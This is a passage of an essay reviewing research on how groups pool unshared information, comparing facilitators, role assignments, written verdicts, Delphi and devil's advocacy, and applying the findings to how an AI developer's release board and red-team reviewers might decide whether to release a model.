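The best argument that getting members to share what only they know is enough to improve a group's decisions comes from studies of what successful groups discuss. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about information all members already had, but only the amount of discussion of information that one member alone had affected the quality of their decisions. The meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues also found that groups that covered more of the facts made better decisions.

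Pushing groups to cover more facts has been less successful. Klocke's training, Mennecke's instructions and the GPT-4o facilitator all brought out more information without improving the groups' choices. Alsobay and colleagues quote the title of a 1996 paper by Dennis, "you can lead a group to information, but you can't make it think". In their model, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch similarly propose that groups must improve both how they discuss information and how they process it.

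Both sets of findings can be right. Groups that share a lot without prompting may also have curious members who are willing to change their minds, and these members would help the group decide well however much it shared. A facilitator can get a less curious group to mention the same facts but can't make its members as curious or as willing to change their minds.

A partial increase in coverage also helps little when the answer depends on having nearly all the facts. GPT-4o's 2.9 extra facts were about a tenth of the total. Suppose a facilitator achieves the same gain with the four reviewers, raising each one's chance of mentioning their concern from 50% to 60%. The chance that all four concerns come up rises only from 6% to 13%. An experiment could easily miss such a small improvement in decisions, even if every panel that heard all the concerns chose correctly.

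If the estimates from the city task held for a group that mentioned all 30 facts, that group would choose Eldoron about two times in three, despite giving Myloria's points extra weight. This is speculative, because the estimates are based on correlations between scores and choices, and few groups can have mentioned nearly everything in ten minutes. But it is a reason not to conclude from the Microsoft experiment that coverage of the facts is unimportant.

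On balance, getting more facts mentioned is necessary in a hidden profile but often not enough. It is most likely to be enough when one fact can settle the question, as when a clue rules out a suspect. This may partly explain why expert roles worked in the homicide mystery while the facilitator failed in the city task, where each fact was only one consideration among many. The address leak resembles both tasks, since a test can settle whether it happens but not how much it matters.

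When a member's role is announced, the others learn that this person has seen evidence they haven't, which gives them a reason to take the answer seriously. GPT-4o, as facilitator, gave them no such reason when it called on a quiet member. It only showed that the member hadn't spoken. A board could combine the two methods by having the chair ask each reviewer by name about the subject that reviewer knows best.

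### What a role assignment would have to specify

Many panels already have roles, such as a security lead or a legal representative. Whether the findings apply to these roles depends on how closely they resemble the ones in the experiments.

| What the experimenters did | The equivalent for a panel judging an AI model | A version that doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Told members who had additional information about each suspect | List who has tested each kind of failure | List job titles or years of experience |
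| Told the group, not just the person with the information | Give every member the list before the discussion | Give each tester a private assignment |
| Matched the roles to the information members had received | Draw up the list from the test records | Draw lots, or leave the list as it was before testing |
| Had members discuss the case and choose together | Have the testers meet before they agree on a report | Have an organiser collect separate submissions |

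Red team organisers can easily make the mistake of assigning roles privately. Giving one tester a brief on privacy and another a brief on security is a sensible way to divide the work, but if the testers don't see each other's briefs, this resembles the forewarning that had no effect in the homicide study. If the testers never talk to each other, there is no discussion for announced roles to improve, and the list of roles is more useful to whoever combines their reports.

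The list of specialities also needs updating, because reviewers find things they weren't looking for. The language reviewer might come across a leaked address during a long conversation in Portuguese. Her colleagues would expect the privacy reviewer to report leaked addresses, and she might assume that the privacy reviewer already knew. A fixed list could therefore make the panel more likely to miss such a finding than if it had no list. The chair can guard against this by asking each reviewer what they found outside their assigned area.

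This kind of role describes the evidence a member has and, unlike the role of devil's advocate, leaves her free to take either side. The privacy reviewer can report the leak and still favour release. For the role to help, she also has to want the panel to succeed, since members labelled as experts shared even less information than others when they were competing.

The announcement could briefly tell the four reviewers that each of them has results nobody else has seen: one from long conversations, one from web pages with planted instructions, one from languages other than English and one from questions about refunds. The chair would then ask about each subject before inviting anyone to say whether the model should be released.

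## Whether to record notes and judgments before discussion

When the chair asks about long conversations, the privacy reviewer can report only what she remembers, and her colleagues will already have opinions when they hear it. Writing something down beforehand could help, depending on what members write and who sees it. The reviewer could record a fact ("the model revealed an address"), record a verdict ("release") and keep it to herself, or send that verdict to the others the night before. The experiments support writing down facts, provided everyone can see them, and count against announcing verdicts early. There is much less evidence on private verdicts.

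### Why sharing everything remembered can still fail

In the first experiment by Lightle and colleagues, students had three minutes to study 30 ratings, ten for each candidate. They then handed in their sheets and wrote down what they could recall, earning 25 cents for each correct rating. On average they recalled a third of the ratings.

The researchers calculated how well a group would do if its members reported everything they remembered, without bias or mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that a member remembers a given fact. As in the sampling model, a group of four keeps a shared fact with probability *r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ and an unshared one with probability *p*.

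In the rounds that steered everyone towards B, the researchers divided the attributes as in 1985. The best candidate, A, had eight unshared good points and four shared bad ones, while B had four shared good points and four unshared bad ones. At a dollar for each good point and minus 50 cents for each bad one, the remembered facts on average favour A only if

8*p* − 2*r* > 4*r* − 2*p*.

This requires *p* to be above 0.58. At the students' actual rate of about 0.33, the remembered facts would make A look worth about $1.05 and B about $2.54, when their true values were $6 and $2. Even a group whose members shared everything they remembered would tend to pick B. Only two of the 18 groups working from memory found the best candidate, compared with all 12 groups that had their sheets in front of them.

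The rounds with sheets always came last, so practice could have helped. Practice probably isn't the main reason, because students in the second experiment played five rounds from memory without steadily improving.

The second experiment also shows how a group can cover nearly all the facts and still go wrong. Each candidate now had seven attributes, and each student saw four of them. Students recalled 85% of their ratings correctly and got 13% wrong. Groups could fill in a checklist as they talked, and they completed 60% of the checklists. In 93% of cases they chose the candidate who scored highest, or tied for highest, on their checklist. The groups were evidently sharing and using what they remembered, but some of the entries were false.

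When a student misremembered a shared fact, the checklist ended up with the right answer 88% of the time. Nobody could correct a mistake about an unshared fact. In 21 of the 26 failures, correcting such a mistake might have led the group to the best candidate. Lightle and colleagues estimate that groups would have succeeded 67% of the time, rather than 35%, if they had corrected mistakes about unshared facts as often as mistakes about shared ones.

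The students' memory errors also tended to favour the candidate they already preferred. They remembered a bad or neutral rating as better than it was 16.5% of the time for their favourite candidate and 7.3% of the time for the others. A privacy reviewer who favours release might similarly remember a full address as just a street name. A note written from memory the day before the meeting would preserve that error, so she should bring the original test log.

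A log can be misleading. Lightle and colleagues recommend some duplication of effort, so that more than one person can vouch for a fact. On an AI panel, a second reviewer could rerun the conversation.

### Private notes and a common list

Keeping the facts at hand stops members from forgetting them, but members can still weigh them badly. In the Microsoft experiment, members could see their lists throughout, and most groups still missed the intended city.

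Private notes may even do harm. In *Overcoming Groupthink Bias with Groupware* (Boyle, Wolfe and Kimble, 1997), groups of four played procurement executives ranking three companies' proposals for an intelligence-gathering system. The best proposal met eight of ten equally important criteria. Each member knew about both of its failings but only two of its eight strengths. Members studied their information for 20 minutes, gave it back and ranked the proposals privately before meeting.

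Some groups then started their discussion immediately, while in others each member first wrote down the facts in silence. Half of each type of group used paper. The other half used laptops that combined everyone's entries on a large display, with a bar showing how many criteria each company met.

| Before discussion | Paper: groups that ranked the best proposal first | Common display: groups that ranked it first |
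|---|---|---|
| Members wrote down facts in silence | 2 of 9 | 7 of 8 |
| Members began talking at once | 9 of 11 | 7 of 9 |

Among the groups using paper, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. Boyle and colleagues had predicted this difference because they thought that reviewing alone the facts one holds would strengthen one's first impression, and that a display of everyone's facts would counteract this. On the videotapes, the groups that had written on paper concentrated on shared facts. When an unshared fact came up, they didn't work out what it implied.

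The display pooled the facts and also totaled them in bars. If members entered everything correctly, the bars showed the right answer before anyone spoke. No such bars exist for a release decision, because nobody has agreed how many wrong refund terms equal one leaked address. So a shared list would probably help a release board less than the display helped these groups.

Nine of the 11 groups that simply started talking succeeded, which is far above the usual rate for a hidden profile. The experimenters had told everyone that the problem had a correct answer and that they might hold unique information and were the experts on it. They had also fixed the weight of every criterion. These conditions may have left less for a display to improve. The result also suggests that a board could gain a good deal just by telling its members that their information differs.

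The list can be simple. In *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, listing and organising the facts helped people identify the worst option as well as the best. Sorting the facts further, by whether each was good or bad and whether it was new, made no difference.

### What happens when members learn each other's verdicts

Suppose the four reviewers begin by each saying "release" in turn. The security reviewer then knows how the vote would go and may listen less carefully when the privacy reviewer describes the leak.

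*Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) reports four experiments. In the first three, participants worked on a hidden profile alone, as if they belonged to a group. Some were given invented preferences for the other members, and others were given none. Everyone then saw the information the other members were supposed to hold. Participants who hadn't been given the others' preferences were more likely to find the best option.

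Knowing the others' choices appears to worsen decisions by reducing attention to the information that follows. *Listen First, Comment Later*, in strategy+business, reports that in a version where participants hired an airline pilot, those who knew the others' choices mostly kept their own and remembered little of what they learned afterward. Their lower attention statistically accounted for their worse decisions. In the first two experiments, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt also ruled out the explanations that participants were bolstering their own position or that the extra information overloaded them.

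Here a reviewer may barely take in the leak, whereas in preference-consistent evaluation she examines it and finds reasons to doubt it. But memory is an imperfect measure of attention, because people can also forget something they considered and dismissed.

*Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* (Jarrett, 2010) describes the fourth experiment, which used real discussions. Sixty groups of three students each chose among three job candidates. Groups that started by exchanging preferences were much worse at sharing the information they needed and at finding the best candidate. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90% of group discussions start this way.

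Withholding preferences at first doesn't guarantee a good decision. Procedures that included this step helped the physicians, but not the Dutch board members or Mennecke's groups. Even so, a chair loses little by postponing the first round of opinions. The main drawback is that easy cases take longer, because the panel can't confirm at the outset that everyone agrees.

### The case for a private verdict

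A reviewer who doesn't announce her verdict before discussion can still write it down, which preserves disagreement that discussion might erase. If the panel's language reviewer arrives opposed to release but soon gives way, the minutes may record a unanimous decision. A sealed note would show that she had disagreed, and perhaps why.

In the 1985 experiment, a quarter of the members whose information favored B still preferred the better candidate, A, before discussion. If each of the four reviewers independently had the same 25% chance of opposing release, 68% of panels (1 − 0.75⁴) would have at least one sealed verdict against it. Support for B grew during the students' discussions, so some of that disagreement would probably disappear before the final vote.

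Disagreement is worth preserving because it tends to improve decisions. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) studied 135 groups of three and found that groups decided better when members began with different preferences. In an experiment on choosing a professor, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues found that groups considered unshared information more when one member disagreed with the rest, and more still when each member preferred a different candidate.

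Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that learning the others' preferences did harm even when one of those others favoured the correct option. This is compatible with the finding that disagreement can help a group. The experiments on disagreement compared groups that disagreed with groups that agreed, while Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt compared people who knew their colleagues' preferences with people who didn't. Members who disagree can bring different facts and arguments into a discussion without a show of hands first.

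A private verdict has two weaknesses. In a strict hidden profile, all four reviewers would write "release", and a chair who opened the notes might take their agreement as reassurance. Writing a verdict may also commit the writer to it. The experiments on people working alone showed that a first preference does harm even if nobody else knows about it, but it isn't clear that writing it down adds to the harm. Stasser and Titus, Lightle and colleagues, and Boyle and colleagues all collected a private preference from every member, so their experiments can't show what would have happened without one. Nine of Boyle and colleagues' 11 groups that talked at once on paper still recovered from private rankings that nearly always put the wrong company first.

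The timing of a reviewer's written verdict probably matters more than whether she writes one. The experiment with plain lists of facts suggests that she should read a common list of findings first. If all the reviewers do so, each sealed verdict will rest on all the concerns and not just one. It will also be more informative, because a reviewer who still favours release will have seen the case against it.

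### Ranking every option

Asking a panel to rank all the options can also keep it from settling too early. A group that only has to name the best option can stop once it has a favourite. To rank the rest, it has to compare them too. In a hidden profile, the best option is usually among those the group would otherwise have ignored.

In a 1996 experiment, *The Rank Order Effect in Group Decision Making*, Hollingshead found that groups told to rank all the options decided better than groups told to choose one. Lightle and colleagues cite it as an earlier case in which members had their information available during discussion, and note that their own experiment was the first of this kind that they knew of in which every group succeeded. Ranking with the facts at hand therefore improves a group's chances but doesn't guarantee success. Boyle and colleagues' groups also had to rank the companies,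 which may be another reason so many of them did well.

If the only options are release and refusal, ranking them is the same as choosing one. A release board would have to add other options, such as releasing the model to a few customers, releasing it without web access, or postponing the decision until someone has tested it in more languages. Adding options may be useful in itself. The leak the privacy reviewer found might not persuade anyone to refuse release outright, but it could lead members to rank "release with shorter conversations" above "release as planned".

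### The nominal group technique and the Delphi method

Two established procedures combine written judgments with an exchange of reasons. In the nominal group technique, members work alone for part of the meeting. The HTA Glossary's *nominal group technique* entry, written for people who assess health technologies, sets out a version for nine to 12 experts:

1. The organisers send the experts a literature review before the meeting.
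2. The experts spend a few minutes writing down their comments on the questions.
3. Each expert in turn contributes one idea, and a moderator writes it on a flip chart.
4. The group puts similar ideas together.
5. Each expert privately ranks the ideas.
6. The moderator tabulates the rankings and shows everyone the result.
7. The experts discuss the overall ranking and rank the ideas again.
8. The moderator presents the final results.

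*Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) uses a shorter version of the nominal group technique, with the steps in a different order. Members write down their own estimates, discuss them, and then make new estimates alone. The group's answer is the median of the new estimates. The difference matters for a release board because the eight-step version brings out members' ideas before anyone ranks them, while the shorter one has members begin with verdicts and share those.

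In the Delphi method, participants never meet. Each answers a questionnaire and can add comments. An organiser sends everyone an anonymised summary of the answers and comments. Participants then answer again, for a fixed number of rounds, and the organiser combines the final answers. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, calls this "a secret ballot plus reasons", which lets hidden information emerge without damaging anyone's reputation.

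Graefe and Armstrong compared Delphi and nominal groups with ordinary meetings and with prediction markets, in which participants trade shares whose price serves as the group's estimate. They asked 227 students, in 11 groups per method, to estimate ten percentages, such as the proportion of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000. The average error was 5.6 percentage points for Delphi, 5.9 for nominal groups, 7.1 for markets and 7.2 for meetings. These differences could be due to chance. Only Delphi was significantly more accurate than an average of the members' first estimates.

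The students liked the nominal group technique best, but their preference is weak evidence in its favour because, as Schulz-Hardt (2012) warns, people are poor at telling whether their group has achieved more than its members could have alone.

Graefe and Armstrong chose questions that no student was likely to have special knowledge about. They expected structured methods to have a larger advantage when participants can tell each other something new, but they didn't test this. No one appears to have directly tested either the nominal group technique or Delphi on a hidden profile.

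The closest evidence on the nominal group technique comes from Boyle and colleagues, whose study included silent writing similar to the technique's second step. Groups did badly when they wrote in silence and then simply talked, but did well when laptops displayed everyone's facts. A board that adopts the silent writing but doesn't list members' facts on a flip chart may therefore do worse than if it had started by talking.

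The worry with Delphi is that participants see each other's answers before giving their final ones. In Graefe and Armstrong's version, the summary listed every participant's estimate next to the comments. If the finding about attention carries over, a reviewer who sees three judgments of "release" may skim the note about leaked addresses. But she can also reread the note without anyone waiting for her to agree.

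Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, recommend collecting detailed reasoning from participants and using it as the feedback. A board could go further by circulating only findings and reasons after the first round and withholding verdicts until everyone has answered again. This would replace the usual Delphi summary with a shared list of facts.

### A procedure for a release board

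These findings suggest that the four reviewers should pool the facts, check them, record private verdicts, discuss, and only then compare positions. In the table, "tested" means experimenters tried the step on a hidden profile and decisions improved, though never with a panel reviewing AI outputs. "Extrapolated" means the support comes from a related finding.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
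| 1. Reviewers bring their test logs and keep them during the discussion | Tested | All 12 of Lightle and colleagues' groups succeeded with their sheets, against two of 18 without. The value of each fact was fixed |
| 2. Each reviewer sends a secretary her findings, with no recommendation, and the secretary puts them on one list | Extrapolated | Boyle and colleagues' common display worked well, but it also counted the criteria |
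| 3. The secretary enters each finding once and notes who observed it separately | Extrapolated | Fiedler and colleagues found that repetition distorts judgment. The names preserve real corroboration |
| 4. A second person reruns any serious finding that only one reviewer reported | Extrapolated | Groups in Lightle and colleagues' study couldn't correct mistakes about unshared facts |
| 5. Everyone reads the whole list before choosing | Tested | People working alone did about three times as well when they read all the lists first |
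| 6. Each reviewer seals a written verdict with her reasons | Untested | It would preserve disagreement, but might also commit her to a view |
| 7. The board discusses the findings before anyone says which way she leans | Tested | Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that groups did worse after exchanging preferences. Instructions to withhold them have had mixed results |
| 8. Members rank release, restricted release, further testing and refusal | Extrapolated | Hollingshead's groups ranked ready-made options, not ones they had added |
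| 9. The chair opens the sealed verdicts and asks anyone who has changed her mind which finding changed it | Untested | A reviewer who can't name a finding may simply have given way |

The fifth step will be the hardest to carry out. The students began without an opinion, but a reviewer who has tested a model for three weeks will have one long before she sees the list. The secretary could reduce this problem by collecting findings as reviewers make them and circulating the list every few days. The language reviewer would then learn about the leaked addresses while she was still testing, and could check whether they also appear in Portuguese.

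## Whether appointed dissent works as well as real disagreement

If the chair opens the sealed verdicts and all four are "release", nobody on the board is inclined to argue for refusal. The chair could still ask one reviewer to do so. That reviewer would be a devil's advocate, a member appointed to argue against the favoured option whatever their own view. Authentic dissent is disagreement from a member who holds the opposing view.

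Two related techniques assign more people to argue. In dialectical inquiry, two sides argue from opposing assumptions. One side might assume that attackers will find the model's weaknesses within days, and the other that few people will bother to look. In the advocacy procedure, each member argues for one of the options, so every option has a defender.

Authentic dissent has the better record, but few studies compare it with appointed dissent on the same outcome. Different studies have measured the number of ideas people had, the quality of a plan, the number of facts a group mentioned, or whether the group found the right answer. A devil's advocate could help a panel produce more ideas and a better plan without anyone hearing about the leaked addresses.

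### Disagreement among people who are all wrong

A dissenter may help because she is right. Even if she is wrong, she may help because the others have to argue with her and more facts come out. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues designed their 2006 experiment to separate these effects. Students read about four candidates for a job as a long-distance pilot. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six points per candidate: three good and three bad for the best, and four good and two bad for each of the others.

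The students memorised the points, handed in their sheets and privately named a favourite. The experimenters then used those preferences to form groups of three, so that they could vary how much the members disagreed while dividing the facts the same way every time.

| Members' favourites before discussion | Groups choosing the best pilot | Facts about the best pilot that came up | Average discussion |
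|---|---|---|---|
| All three favour the same weaker candidate | 7% | 46% | 15 minutes |
| Two favour one weaker candidate, the third another | 28% | 58% | 24 minutes |
| Each favours a different weaker candidate | 25% | 58% | 27 minutes |
| Two favour one weaker candidate, the third the best | 65% | 77% | 23 minutes |
| Two favour different weaker candidates, the third the best | 59% | 77% | 28 minutes |

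All 19 groups with full information chose the best pilot. When every member initially preferred a wrong pilot, 12 of 46 groups (26%) chose the best one if members disagreed, compared with two of 28 (7%) if they agreed. A difference that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming. The result is still remarkable because groups rarely choose an option that no member preferred at the start.

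The success rate rose to 62% when one member favoured the best pilot. These members had no better information than their colleagues and couldn't have proved their case alone. If a group's choice had depended only on how many members backed each candidate, one supporter in a group of three would have prevailed about a third of the time. Apparently the supporter kept the group discussing the best pilot until enough facts had come out to show that this candidate was the right choice. However, the experimenters couldn't randomly assign who would favour the best pilot. Students who picked that candidate from misleading facts may have been better judges or more stubborn than the others.

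Groups with one dissenter decided no differently from groups in which all three members disagreed. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers did find a difference. Half of the groups whose members all disagreed chose correctly, compared with 5% of those with a single dissenter. The best candidate's lead was smaller in that experiment, so a group needed more of the facts to see it. There were also only three candidates, so when the members had three different favourites, one of them always favoured the best candidate from the start.

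### How much of the gain came from talking more

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues combined discussion time, the share of facts mentioned and the number of repetitions into one measure, discussion intensity. Groups that disagreed scored much higher on it. They were also less inclined to repeat shared facts and facts that supported their own preferences.

When all the members were wrong, discussion intensity statistically accounted for all the extra attention that groups gave to the best pilot, and that attention accounted for their better decisions. Reduced bias explained some of the extra attention on its own, but added nothing once the researchers controlled for intensity. They warn against concluding that only intensity matters, since other experiments had made groups discuss more without improving their decisions. To decide better, a group probably has to talk more and also be less attached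 to its first answer. Real disagreement may do both, whereas an instruction to share more may only make the group talk more.

More discussion alone might not bring out all four of the reviewers' concerns. Groups that agreed mentioned 42% of their unshared facts, and groups that disagreed without anyone being right mentioned about 58%. If each concern independently had the same chance of being mentioned, all four would come up in about 3% of meetings where the reviewers agreed and 11% of meetings where they disagreed and no one was right.

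Given these results, the failure of the 1985 experiment needs explaining, because Stasser and Titus also tried to divide their groups. They gave members different facts, hoping this would lead to different preferences, but by a later calculation, at most about a quarter of the groups had the intended split. That split was also two against two, and perhaps two equal factions argue less productively than a majority and a lone dissenter.

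When the only choices are release and refusal, members who disagree can't all be wrong. With four pilots to choose from, disagreement was likely. In a pre-test, students who saw partial information split 25%, 33% and 31% among the three weaker candidates, and 11% favoured the best one. Three students picked at random would all favour the same weaker candidate only about 8% of the time. If instead 89% of reviewers favoured release and 11% refusal, four reviewers picked at random would all favour release 63% of the time.

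### The case for appointing a dissenter

Most of the support for appointed dissent comes from research on business strategy. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared groups using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or an ordinary search for consensus. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. Members of the consensus groups were happier with their group and more willing to accept its decision.

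Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, while consensus groups did not. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison over time with middle managers and found that the two techniques worked better with practice.

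It is less clear which technique is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups and found the reverse of the 1986 result. Groups using devil's advocacy developed better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but they took longer to produce their plans.

Greitemeyer and colleagues cite Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis as evidence that appointed dissent generally improves group decisions. Much of this research compared appointed dissent with following an expert's unchallenged plan. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise it as showing that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both do better than following such a plan. This is an easy standard to beat, but a realistic one for a board that would otherwise read a summary from the product team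 and approve it.

Greitemeyer and colleagues point out that in the usual experiments, every member received the same information. A devil's advocate may therefore have helped members make better use of what they already knew, and a written critique could do the same for a person working alone. These experiments can't show whether appointed dissent brings out something that only one member knows.

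### The case against

The psychologist Nemeth argues that someone playing the role of dissenter can't reproduce the effect of someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that tested this. Each participant favoured low compensation in a legal case and learned that two other people agreed. Another person, B, argued for high compensation. Some participants believed this was B's real opinion, and others believed the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The experimenters had written B's arguments in advance, so both groups received the same ones.

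Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had mostly thought of more support for the view they already held, instead of considering the case more widely. If the same happened on a release board, an appointed critic could leave the other reviewers more convinced that the model was safe.

A second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. Some participants knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the assigned position, others knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and the rest didn't know the advocate's real opinion. Authentic dissent did better than all three versions of the devil's advocate.

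The version in which the advocate really held the assigned position is the most useful for a chair, because it suggests that the label itself is part of why appointed dissent works less well. If the privacy reviewer opposes release, making her the official devil's advocate could weaken her case, since colleagues can tell themselves that she is only doing her job. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth adds that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

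Neither outcome is the same as finding a correct answer, and reading scripted arguments is different from a live discussion. An experiment with 201 employees and managers came closer to a real meeting. Groups of three either agreed at the outset or had a dissenting member, and some groups used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to keep groups from seeking mainly information that supported their preference. But the experiment measured what groups chose to look up, not whether members reported what they already knew.

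### Appointed dissent when the facts are divided

Greitemeyer and colleagues tested the advocacy procedure on hidden profiles. They gave 28 groups of three students four decisions in a row, such as which flat to rent or which professor to hire. In half of the groups, each member argued for one option for three minutes, then for the next, and then for the last. Members switched options so that nobody became too attached to one, and so that each could mention everything they knew, since someone who only defended an option would have no chance to report its faults.

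The advocacy groups mentioned 76% of the shared facts and 44% of the unshared ones, compared with 69% and 38% for groups that held an ordinary discussion. The advocacy groups also improved with practice, mentioning 37% of their unshared facts in the first task and 49% in the fourth, while the other groups did not improve.

None of this clearly improved their choices. Across both kinds of group, groups reached the right answer in only 7% of the hidden profiles, and each time a member had favoured it from the start. In 91% of the cases with a clear majority before discussion, the group followed it. Groups that changed sides every three minutes had heard arguments for every option, yet they went back to the one they had first preferred.

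With 14 groups per condition, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement, so it doesn't prove that the procedure is useless. It was also a hard test, because all three members began with the same wrong favourite in three-quarters of the cases. A board would want an appointed dissenter in exactly that situation.

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions about Stasser's homicide mystery than groups that discussed the case freely. The devil's advocate was a group member with instructions to question assumptions, probe the others' reasoning and encourage them to think differently (Roberto, 2012).

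The results may differ because Greitemeyer's advocates made speeches for an option, whereas Waddell's asked questions, which is a more direct way to find out what someone else knows. The mystery was also easier to solve, because a single clue can clear a suspect. Waddell and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink when the facts point more strongly towards the wrong answer. They also found more personal friction in groups with a devil's advocate, and recommend the technique only for teams already used to criticising each other's ideas constructively.

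### Language models as devil's advocates

Giving the dissenting role to an AI model could spare the human members some of that friction, because none of them would have to risk offending a colleague. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave this role to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. Groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with a second AI model giving them a prediction for each case. The researchers had deliberately trained this second model on skewed data, so it was right 66% of the time overall but only 48% of the time for Black defendants with few previous crimes.

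Versions of the devil's advocate differed in whether they challenged the majority's opinion or the AI model's prediction, and whether they raised questions only at the start or kept responding throughout the discussion. The version that kept challenging the prediction made groups better at judging when to follow it. Challenging the majority had no significant effect.

This is a useful hint for boards that rely on an AI judge's scores or an AI-written summary, since members could direct the challenge at the AI's output instead of at each other. But every member saw the same eight facts about each defendant, so no one had private information to share. The groups that made the best decisions also rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so a board that judged the technique by how its meetings felt might drop the version that worked.

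Later studies looked at people who already disagreed but had little power. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member said of the AI devil's advocate, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But junior members described its effect on decisions as subtle, and one doubted it was worth the mental effort.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares two ways to help such members. When an AI model produced its own arguments against the majority, the discussion became broader and the atmosphere improved. When it reworded the minority's messages to hide who had written them, participants often felt less safe and less satisfied. The language reviewer may find it easier to hear a similar worry from an AI model than to see her own worry reworded.

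The most encouraging result comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 138 groups of three used text chat to choose one of three candidates for a faculty post. Members' information sheets stayed on the screen. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 monitored the chat and intervened when it judged that this would help. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It had no information about the candidates beyond what members said.

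| | No help | GPT-5 writing to each member privately | GPT-5 writing to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three members chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (33%) | 26 of 46 (57%) | 26 of 46 (57%) |
| Unshared facts about the best candidate mentioned, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

This contrasts with the GPT-4o facilitator that Alsobay and colleagues tested, which brought out more facts without improving the choice. It is unclear whether the devil's advocate, a role GPT-4o didn't have, made the difference, because Córdova and colleagues tested the three kinds of message only as a package, and nearly everyone saw a summary as well. They also told participants exactly how to identify the best candidate, by counting "exceptional" ratings, which left little room to play down an unwelcome fact.

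The scoring may also have exaggerated the gain. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to vote unanimously. In some groups, two members may already have favored the best candidate, so only the third needed persuading. Winning over that member would improve the score without changing the majority's choice.

The greatest limitation for a board whose members all agree is that these groups started out divided. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so one of the three had reason to favour the best candidate from the start. GPT-5 may have helped the groups use a disagreement they already had. In Alsobay's city task, by contrast, every member's list favoured the same wrong city. Córdova and colleagues suggest testing their facilitator in that harder situation. Until somebody does, it is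 unclear whether an AI devil's advocate can make up for a missing dissenter.

### What a board can do when nobody disagrees

The surest remedy would be to choose members who disagree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recommend this, but it works only if the organisation knows people's opinions in advance and can pick a new group for each decision. A standing release board can't do that, but it could invite a guest, such as a red team member who tested the model and thinks the company should hold it back. The guest's dissent would be authentic, and they would probably bring facts as well.

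A board can also look for milder disagreement among its own members. Four votes for "release" may include one from a reviewer who nearly voted the other way. The chair could ask each reviewer which finding came closest to changing their mind, and whoever has the most serious doubt could explain it without pretending to hold a view. Offering more options would also help, because reviewers who all prefer release to refusal may still disagree about whether to allow long conversations or web access. The pilot experiment suggests that such disagreement can be productive even if nobody has the right answer yet. As Nemeth puts it, "A challenge to the majority position actually liberates people", even when the challenger is wrong.

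Disagreement helps only if members express it, which *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) also examines among AI models. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend that leaders invite other people's views instead of pressing their own, and that groups make criticism a normal part of the job. They cite experiments in which each practice improved decisions on hidden profiles. They think these practices might even lead unanimous groups to discuss a decision as thoroughly as divided ones, though this has not been tested.

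If the chair still wants a devil's advocate, the homicide mystery suggests that this person should ask questions. Asking "What did you see in the long conversations?" could bring out the leak, but a devil's advocate who has never heard of the leak could not reveal it by arguing against release. The role should go to a reviewer who has no strong objection, so that nobody mistakes a real objection for part of the act. An AI model could take the role instead, provided it has the list of findings and the chair asks the reviewers to answer its questions from their test logs.

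The board should also try the procedure on models that it has good reason to release, since most unanimous boards may be right. In Greitemeyer and colleagues' fourth task, each member's own facts already pointed to the best option, and 89% of groups chose it. The advocacy procedure had no significant effect on decisions in that task either, but the experiment had so few groups that it could easily have missed a harmful effect.

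## What is known of red teams and release boards at AI developers

The remedies described so far all assume that boards sometimes face a hidden profile. At an AI developer, nobody divides the facts on purpose and reviewers have weeks to exchange written reports, so the problem may be much rarer there than in laboratory experiments.

### Why a real review might not contain a hidden profile

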